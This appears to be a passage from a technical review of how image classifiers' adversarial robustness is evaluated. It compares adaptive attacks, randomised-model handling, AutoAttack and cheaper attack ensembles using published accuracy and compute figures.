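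An attack can fail the test and still produce genuine adversarial examples. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defences also failed it, including two from AutoAttack, so better attacks on the same defences probably exist. The test is most useful when accuracy is still high after AutoAttack, because evaluators can run it with AutoAttack's own components.

### Building an adaptive attack

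If a diagnosis finds a fault, someone has to design an attack around it. Tramèr and colleagues describe this process for thirteen defences, including their failed attempts. They read each defence's paper and code, guess why the standard attack fails, test the guess, and change the attack accordingly. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried, and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

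The k-Winners-Take-All defence is a good example. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network. The second method is often weak because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance, so the number of steps wasn't the main problem. They then plotted the gap between the top two scores as they moved an image in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, even though the image changed by only 0.1% across the whole plot. The gradient described the flat stretch around the current image but not the jumps, which determined the label.

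A staircase has the same problem. Suppose each step is 0.01 wide and 0.01 high. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so you can't use it to find which way is up. But the average height over a window 0.01 wide rises with a constant slope of 1.

Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to the loss. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random points around the current image to estimate the average slope over that neighbourhood. Robust accuracy fell to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network and to 0% on a version without adversarial training.

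The attack takes at least two million passes per image, over 200 times as many as AutoAttack. It is still feasible on a few hundred images, which are enough to refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

The result also means the defence made adversarial training worse, since an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 by Wong and colleagues keeps 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds real adversarial examples, and masked gradients weaken the training attack as much as the test attack.

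Other defences require a new loss. *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the scores shift too much. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. It can recognise attacks that look for the smallest change, because they stop right at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. It can also recognise PGD, which pushes far past the boundary and produces abnormally confident predictions.

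Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and minimized the squared distance between its logits and those of the altered image:

$$\| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2$$

Here x′ is the altered image and x_t is the ordinary one. The altered image then has the confidence of an ordinary image. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Averaging the new loss over random noise reduced the detection rate to 0%. The defence's designers had also averaged over noise, but they kept the standard loss, and their attack rarely succeeded.

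### Models that use randomness

The usual remedy for a random model is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several runs on the same image. With r₁ to r_n as the random choices in n runs,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L(f_r(x), y)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

With 20 runs, the noise in the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 4.5, but each step takes 20 times as many passes.

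Croce and Hein tested randomised defences in 2020 using 20 runs, with these results at a perturbation limit of 8/255. ME-Net randomly removes pixels and reconstructs the image. The JEM models come from Grathwohl and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble by Wang and colleagues | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
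| ME-Net, ordinary training | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |

AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper in all nine cases, including three more tests at 4/255, and the difference was over ten points in seven of the nine. The original evaluators had clearly overestimated robustness because of randomness. AutoAttack's own scores may still not be close to the truth, since no stronger attack was run to check them.

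Randomness in a model also affects what counts as a successful attack. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. With a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Counting a single error as a break would make almost every randomized model look worthless, so evaluators average accuracy over several runs.

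AutoAttack's version for random models did not fully allow for this. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that the software accepted an altered image as adversarial after the model misclassified it once. The attack could therefore return an image that the model usually classified correctly, which made the final score too high.

The paper examined diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. The accompanying code by Liu, Liu and colleagues, *AutoAttackFix*, tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. On one purification model, this lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.20% to 40.62% for the l-infinity budget and from 77.15% to 70.70% for the l2 budget. Before the correction, 20 steps of PGD with ten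 averaged gradients was the stronger attack, leaving accuracy at 44.73% and 71.68%, respectively.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already found PGD with averaged gradients generally stronger than AutoAttack on such defences. It also shows that when a model runs a long loop, measured robustness can depend heavily on how the attack computes gradients. For one version of purification, robust accuracy was 70.47% under an attack using the adjoint method, which computes gradients without storing every step, but 35.96% with ordinary backpropagation through the full process.

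A thorough attack on these models takes a lot of compute. *ADBM* (2024) used 200 PGD steps, averaged 20 gradients at each step, and found that increasing either number didn't help. If the defence takes 100 denoising steps per image, the attack has to run the denoising network about 800,000 times per image, counting forward and backward passes. Few evaluators have enough compute to do that for 10,000 images.

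### Searching for attacks automatically

Designing an attack by hand takes expertise and time. Yao and colleagues automated part of the work with Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that assembles attacks from known parts. It first searches for a version of the model that is easier to attack by removing layers or replacing their gradients with substitutes. It then tries combinations of attack methods, settings and losses.

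To save compute, the tool tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one candidate remains. It then searches for a second attack on the images that survived the first, then a third. The search runs again for each new model.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, the tool lowered robust accuracy by at least three percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The table shows some of the results.

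| Model | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, adversarially trained | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarially trained | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021), adversarially trained | 59.64% | 59.56% |
| Zhang and Wang | 36.74% | 37.11% |
| Random input transformations, ε = 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained, ε = 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
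| Stutz and colleagues, with a detector | 77.64% | 26.87% |

The tool gained at most 0.08 points on five top adversarially trained models from RobustBench, but up to 51 points on defences that change how the model processes an image. The largest gains required extra compute. Against the defence by Stutz and colleagues, the tool combined eight attacks instead of three. Against k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues raised the time limit for each attack to 30 seconds per image, and the final attack took 38 hours, while AutoAttack took under three.

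The search itself took between 40 minutes and 26 hours per model, which is hard to justify for an ordinary adversarially trained model. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, the tool searched for almost ten hours and gained 0.02 points, though the attack it found ran more than twice as fast as AutoAttack.

The search tool can only combine parts it already contains. On *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, it reduced robust accuracy to 3.07%, while a hand-built attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0%. Both scores show that the defence fails, so the difference hardly matters. But if breaking a defence requires a new idea, that defence could still get a high score from the tool.

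### Whether AutoAttack is enough

RobustBench argues that evaluators can usually estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restrict the kinds of models they test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defence. On that view, a high score from any fixed set of attacks has very limited value.

The two sides mostly studied different models. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not how it computes an answer, so an adaptive attack has no special component to target. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke changed the computation, with new layers, random noise or detectors.

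For adversarially trained models, the evidence favours RobustBench. Its leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved next to the AutoAttack score. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, Croce and colleagues reported the following:

| Rank in 2021 | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.58% | 66.56% | 2 images |
| 2 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 1 image |
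| 3 | 64.64% | 64.58% | 6 images |

Liu and colleagues reproduce an older list of AutoAttack results for 44 CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity budgets. The models' original papers reported a lower score than AutoAttack for only five models, and never by more than 0.06 points. The larger pool of attacks that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 also added very little.

This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the attacks are similar. The extra attack that produced the lower scores in the table is another gradient method that targets each wrong class, and the best attacks that Yao and colleagues found for adversarially trained models were all variations on APGD. If these methods all miss the same adversarial examples, comparing their results won't reveal it.

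Developers can also adapt to the test by trying many training methods and publishing the one with the best AutoAttack score. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on leaderboard models partly for this reason.

A new training method can also mask gradients, even without changing the architecture. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the planted-example test on Zhang and Xu's defence, and the AutoAttack component they used still missed some examples. The defence's true robust accuracy may therefore be well below the 36.45% measured with AutoAttack. For an unfamiliar training method, it is worth running the planted-example test on about 100 images before trusting a high score.

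Tramèr and colleagues are right that a defence that changes the computation at inference needs an attack designed for it. A low AutoAttack score still shows that such a defence is not robust, but a high score is weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked the new component directly. Even that attack may be too weak, as the designers' own adaptive attacks were on the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

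## Cheaper sequences and adjustable budgets

AutoAttack probably misses very few adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained model, but it is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put its running time on one Nvidia V100 graphics card at about 114.6 and 177.0 hours for the top two CIFAR-10 models of the time. Several research groups have since reached nearly the same scores, or slightly lower ones, with far fewer passes.

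### Searching for a better sequence

Each attack in AutoAttack starts afresh, so it doesn't benefit from the progress of earlier ones. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), each attack instead starts from the image that the previous one returned. Even if the model still classifies that image correctly, the image can be much closer to a decision boundary than the original. Between attacks, a projection brings the total change back within ε.

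The hard part is choosing the sequence. Mao and colleagues allowed seven options at each position (six attacks and "do nothing"), with eight possible perturbation sizes and eight possible step counts. For a sequence of three, that makes (8 × 8 × 7)³, or about 90 million candidates. They searched with a genetic algorithm:

1. Create a set of random sequences.
2. Score each by the robust accuracy it leaves and the number of gradient steps it takes.
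3. Combine and randomly alter the better sequences to make new ones, then repeat from step 2.

The search used 4,000 training images and took three days on one graphics card. The winning sequence ran 50 steps of a PGD attack aimed at specific wrong classes, then 25 more steps of the same attack, and then 125 steps with the margin loss.

Mao and colleagues put the full procedure, which also tries shortened versions of the sequence, at 800 gradient steps per image, or about 1,600 passes. AutoAttack uses 9,700 passes on an image that survives all its attacks. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, the procedure left 59.45% robust accuracy, slightly below AutoAttack's 59.53%. An ensemble of similar attacks that each started from the original image left 60.12% with the same 800 steps, so starting each attack from the previous one's output does seem to help.

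Mao and colleagues also searched for a separate sequence for each model, which lowered the score on this model to 59.38%. The search took three days and broke only seven more images, too few to justify the time. Reusing a sequence avoids the search, but they warn that a sequence found on one defence may not work on another.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, went back to separate attacks and automated the choice of which to include. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble A. In each round it adds the attack a and step count t with the highest value of

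$$\frac{Q(A \oplus \langle a, t\rangle) - Q(A)}{t}$$

where Q is the share of images that an ensemble breaks. This is the ordering rule in its better form, which counts only newly broken images. AutoAE stops when no candidate breaks a new image or when the next addition would take the total past 1,000 steps.

Here is a made-up example with 100 images:

| Candidate | Steps | Images broken | Per step, round 1 | New images in round 2 | Per step, round 2 |
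|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 32 | 32 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 64 | 36 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.06 |
| PGD on DLR | 32 | 30 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Targeted PGD | 63 | 40 | 0.63 | 9 | 0.14 |

AutoAE picks the short cross-entropy attack in round 1. The DLR attack does almost as well in that round, but it mostly succeeds on the same images, so AutoAE picks the targeted attack in round 2.

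Adding an attack to a large ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller version of the same ensemble. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that AutoAE breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble from the same pool with the same number of steps. The guarantee is loose, and it covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Liu and colleagues built their l-infinity ensemble on a model that ranked only 49th on the leaderboard, then ran it unchanged on much stronger ones. Their ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and Mao's method on all but one of 45 leading models across both norms, and beat the best known result on 29. Most of the CIFAR-10 gains were below 0.1 percentage points, though the ensembles lowered one l2 model's robust accuracy from 67.68% to 64.40%.

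One of their results looks wrong. An ensemble they built specifically for the top l-infinity model, by Rebuffi and colleagues, lowered robust accuracy to 46.3%, twenty points below the 66.53% from their general ensemble, even though it contained no new kind of attack. Three years later, Pan and colleagues still listed 66.56% as the best known result for what appears to be the same model, and their own attack only lowered it to 66.51%. The 46.3% figure is best ignored until someone checks the 2,000 or so extra adversarial examples, which would take one forward pass each.

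### Giving up on hard images

An evaluator can also save compute on images that attacks are unlikely to break. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) does this with A³, which is unrelated to Yao and colleagues' similarly named search tool. A³ runs PGD on the margin loss, with two additions.

The first addition chooses better starting points. An existing method gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1, takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores, and begins PGD from there. A³ does the same in its first run and records the weights that led to successful attacks. In later runs it favours the signs from those recorded weights for the true class and one randomly chosen other class, and the remaining weights stay random.

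On some models, the successful starts had lowered the true class's score, as expected. On others they had raised it, which Liu and colleagues suspect is a symptom of gradient masking. The learned directions mattered most on this second group. With 150 steps per image, Zhang and Xu's defence kept 42.52% accuracy with random directions, 40.01% with learned ones and 55.47% with the learned directions reversed. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, the three accuracies were within 0.2 points of one another.

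A³ also ranks the images by their loss before each new run and skips those furthest from misclassification. It skips none in the first run, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and eventually 97%. The number of steps per run grows from 25 to 50, so the remaining images each get more steps.

A skipped image still counts as correctly classified, so the final score remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. But most of the images counted as correct have faced only a few short attacks, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving AutoAttack.

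The table adds up forward and backward passes over the whole test set.

| Model | AutoAttack | A³ | Passes, AutoAttack | Passes, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.42% | 58.8 million | 6.1 million |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 40.22% | 39.83% | 41.4 million | 4.1 million |
| Zhang and Xu | 36.45% | 36.21% | 38.5 million | 16.7 million |

A³ gave a lower score than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 models tested, by 0.1 points on average, and used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. It saved least on the models whose robustness was most in doubt. On Zhang and Xu's defence and two others whose published scores AutoAttack had cut by more than 20 points, it used about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

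### Improving the attack itself

Pan and colleagues let the attack break the rules for a while. Their Constraint Relaxation attack aims at a few likely wrong classes in turn and halves its step size every 30 steps. For the first ten steps of each block, the perturbation may exceed ε by one step size. Later in the block, a single step pulls it back inside a tighter limit, to shake it out of a poor position. With ε = 8/255, the schedule begins like this:

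| Steps | Step size | Limit for the first ten steps | Limit at the 21st step | Limit otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4/255 | 12/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| 31–60 | 2/255 | 10/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| 61–90 | 1/255 | 9/255 | 7/255 | 8/255 |

After every step, the program clips a copy of the image to the 8/255 limit and tests that copy, so every successful attack stays within the threat model. From the second restart on, it attacks only images that came close to being misclassified.

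The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 leaderboard models, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. On the WideResNet-28-10 that took 6.8 hours in the earlier runtime estimate, it reduced accuracy to 67.21% with 190 passes per image, compared with 67.31% and 6,660 passes for AutoAttack.

That 35-fold saving overstates the method's advantage a little. AutoAttack's two APGD components take only 1,440 passes per image on this network, and the other two components find almost nothing. Compared with the APGD components alone, the saving is between sevenfold and eightfold. The relaxation can't explain much of the saving, because robust accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points on the top three CIFAR-10 models when Pan and colleagues switched it off. Most of the efficiency probably comes from choosing a few good targets and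 dropping images the attack is unlikely to break.

The extra successes seem to be real. On one model, the attack broke every image that AutoAttack had broken, plus 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed on ten of them with every seed, so AutoAttack's fixed settings evidently make it miss a few images even when it is rerun many times.

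Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, changed even less. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop. They used cross-entropy for that first gradient and the DLR loss for the rest. In a stronger version, called A+, a few opening steps push each image away from its tenth-ranked class, until the choice of class settles down. They tested the versions on the same WideResNet-28-10 with one Nvidia H100 graphics card:

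| Attack, 100 steps | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD on DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

A+ comes within 15 images of targeted APGD in a seventh of the time. Changing a single gradient gains more than half a point over plain DLR, which is surprising. The paper offers little explanation, but the order of the results was the same on every dataset tested. The gap to targeted APGD was usually below 0.2 points, though it reached 0.70 on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

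If the evaluator plans to run targeted APGD anyway, A+ hardly saves any time. Running A+ first took 2,080 seconds in total, compared with 2,106 with cross-entropy first, because the inputs that survive still have to go through all nine targets.

*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2026) presents a method that reduces the computation within each pass. An attack step changes the image only slightly, so many layers compute almost the same values as in the previous step. The method recomputes some layers and reuses stored values for the others. Stopping an attack early is a special case in which every layer runs for the first few steps and none runs afterwards, so the best layer-by-layer schedule is at least as good as the best early stop.

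That schedule is hard to find because a network with 28 layers and an attack of 20 steps allow 2^560 possible schedules. Instead of searching, Hou and colleagues use a rule to decide which layers to recompute. They report stronger attacks than the alternatives with the same compute. They also report similar results with 30% of the compute, but that figure is for adversarial training and doesn't show how much an evaluation would save. Reusing stored values makes the gradients and class scores approximate, so an evaluator should confirm each successful attack with an ordinary forward pass.

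### Building an ensemble to a budget

All of these methods use a roughly fixed amount of compute. An evaluator with a limited compute budget needs to know which attacks use it best, and published comparisons are a poor guide because they give different attacks different amounts of compute. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks under a common limit on forward and backward passes, which it calls queries.

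The benchmark judges an attack by its results at every perturbation budget at once. For each image, it records the smallest perturbation that the attack found. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and a stronger attack leaves less area under the curve. Taking the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image gives the pool's own curve, called the frontier. The attack's optimality is then

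$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at ε = 0.1, so that the rectangle around the curves has an area of 0.09. If the frontier's area is 0.030 and the attack's is 0.036, the optimality is 0.054/0.060, or 90%. A score of 100% means only that nothing else in the pool did better.

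*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes results for 102 attacks on nine networks. A few attacks, including APGD, did consistently well, but the software mattered as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. Anyone who uses library code to assemble an ensemble that needs less compute should first check each attack on a model with a known score.

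Scionis and colleagues used the optimality index to build ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They ran every attack in their pool on 17 models for up to 1,000 queries, with extra runs from five random starts and toward nine wrong classes. They recorded the best perturbation every ten queries. A greedy algorithm then allocated the budget in blocks of 100 queries. Like AutoAE, it chose the addition with the largest gain per unit of computation, but here the gain was the increase in average optimality over the 17 models.

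For l-infinity, the algorithm produced this allocation, in which each larger ensemble extends the smaller one:

| Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minimum-norm APGD, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| Minimum-norm APGD, DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

FMN and PDPGD are existing gradient attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Minimum-norm APGD is a new version of APGD that tightens its limit on the size of the change after a success and loosens it after a failure. Random restarts use almost all of the extra queries.

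Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other models, with 1,000 images each. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack.

| Norm | Matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy | Matches or beats it over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 12 of 13 |
| l-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 10 of 13 |

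The l-infinity result at the standard ε is weaker than it looks, because four of the five comparisons are ties. This is partly because the greedy algorithm optimized the whole curve, while AutoAttack targets only one point on it.

The ensemble's better l2 results on all 13 models also need a caveat, because none of those models was trained specifically against l2 changes. The study included four CIFAR-10 models that were, but all four were among the 17 used to build the ensembles. The 12,000-query ensemble tied with AutoAttack on three of them and was one image behind on the other. AutoAttack's l2 version may therefore be weak mainly on models trained for a different norm. For example, on one ImageNet model trained for l-infinity, it left 20.3% accuracy under l2, compared with 15.5% for the ensemble.

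The ensembles cost the same on every model, whereas AutoAttack's cost depends on how many images survive. Under l-infinity, it ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries per image on the 13 models. These four show the pattern:

| Model | AutoAttack | Queries | 4,000-query ensemble | 12,000-query ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 192 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 32.2% | 3,244 | 33.7% | 33.1% |
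| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 6,558 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 6,691 | 67.8% | 67.8% |

On the first model, the smallest ensemble takes over 20 times as many queries as AutoAttack to reach the same score of zero, because it must find the smallest successful change and can't stop at the first success. On the last model, it takes 40% fewer queries than AutoAttack and gives the same score. The largest ensemble takes more queries than AutoAttack on every model, so under l-infinity it makes sense only for an evaluator who wants the whole curve of scores across budgets. Running AutoAttack separately at ten budgets would usually take far more queries than the largest ensemble.

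The smallest ensemble, with 4,000 queries, is good enough for ranking models. Scionis and colleagues ordered all 30 models by the area under their curves, and the order was the same at all three query levels in six of eight combinations of dataset and norm. The other two showed only a tie and a few swaps between neighbours. The smallest ensemble is therefore well suited to rejecting weak candidates early.

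### Passes and seconds

Nearly all of the advertised speed-ups are reductions in the number of passes. Pan and colleagues report AutoAttack's running time in hours but don't report a running time for their own attack. On the model that took AutoAttack 114.6 hours, their attack needed 42 times fewer passes, so it would have taken less than three hours if every pass took equally long.

That is only a guess, though a reasonable one. In Melis and colleagues' timings, forward-only passes and gradient passes took about the same time, so the mix of passes may not matter much. But a count of passes leaves out the time spent sorting images, checking for successes and running half-empty batches. With Hou and colleagues' method, the count is meaningless because a pass may skip most of the network.

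Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured running time in seconds on one machine, so their speed-ups, sevenfold in the table above and up to eightfold under l2, are the most reliable of these figures. However, they compared A+ only with targeted APGD. In another test, on a leaderboard model with five restarts for the untargeted attack, A+ took 6,340 seconds and targeted APGD took 11,163, a speed-up of only 1.8 times.

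### What the cheaper methods leave out

Most of the attacks that use less compute have no substitute for the black-box Square Attack. A³, the Constraint Relaxation attack and A+ are all gradient attacks. AutoAE's pool contained no black-box attack. Neither did the pool used by Scionis and colleagues, who acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients. Mao and colleagues included in their pool one attack that works from the model's outputs, but the l-infinity sequence their search selected doesn't use it.

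A search for attack sequences that need less compute may select different attacks depending on the model it is run on. On an adversarially trained model, Square Attack takes thousands of passes and succeeds on no inputs that the other attacks missed, so any search that ranks attacks by successes per pass will discard it. On a model with masked gradients, such as k-Winners-Take-All, the same search might well have put Square Attack first.

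The scores also come largely from leaderboard models, and the entry rules exclude many awkward defences. Good results on 105 such models are strong evidence about another leaderboard model, but weak evidence about a defence with a new kind of layer.

| Method | Main saving | Unit | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Adversarial Attacks | About 6 times | Gradient steps | Superseded by later methods |
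| AutoAE | At most 1,000 steps per image | Gradient steps | Replacing AutoAttack's gradient attacks on standard models |
| A³ | 10.4 times forward, 5.4 times backward | Passes | The same |
| Constraint Relaxation | 38.3 times forward, 15.9 times backward | Passes | The same, for l-infinity |
| A+ | Up to about 8 times, against targeted APGD | Seconds | Screening |
| Activation reuse | No figure for evaluation | Layer computations | Screening and adversarial training |
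| 4,000-query ensemble | Up to 40% on robust models | Passes | Screening and ranking |
| 12,000-query ensemble | None under l-infinity | Passes | Whole curves, and l2 tests of models trained for other norms |

None of these fully replaces AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence. Running AutoAttack before publication is also useful for comparison, because most published scores come from it. A model tested with a slightly stronger attack would look slightly worse than equally robust rivals.

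For internal work on adversarially trained models, a sensible default is to run the Constraint Relaxation attack, then Square Attack on 100 random inputs that survive it. On the WideResNet-28-10, this takes at most 2.4 million passes, compared with 66.6 million for AutoAttack. At the speed assumed in the earlier estimate, that is about 15 minutes instead of 6.8 hours. If Square Attack breaks even one of the 100 inputs, the evaluator should run the full ensemble.
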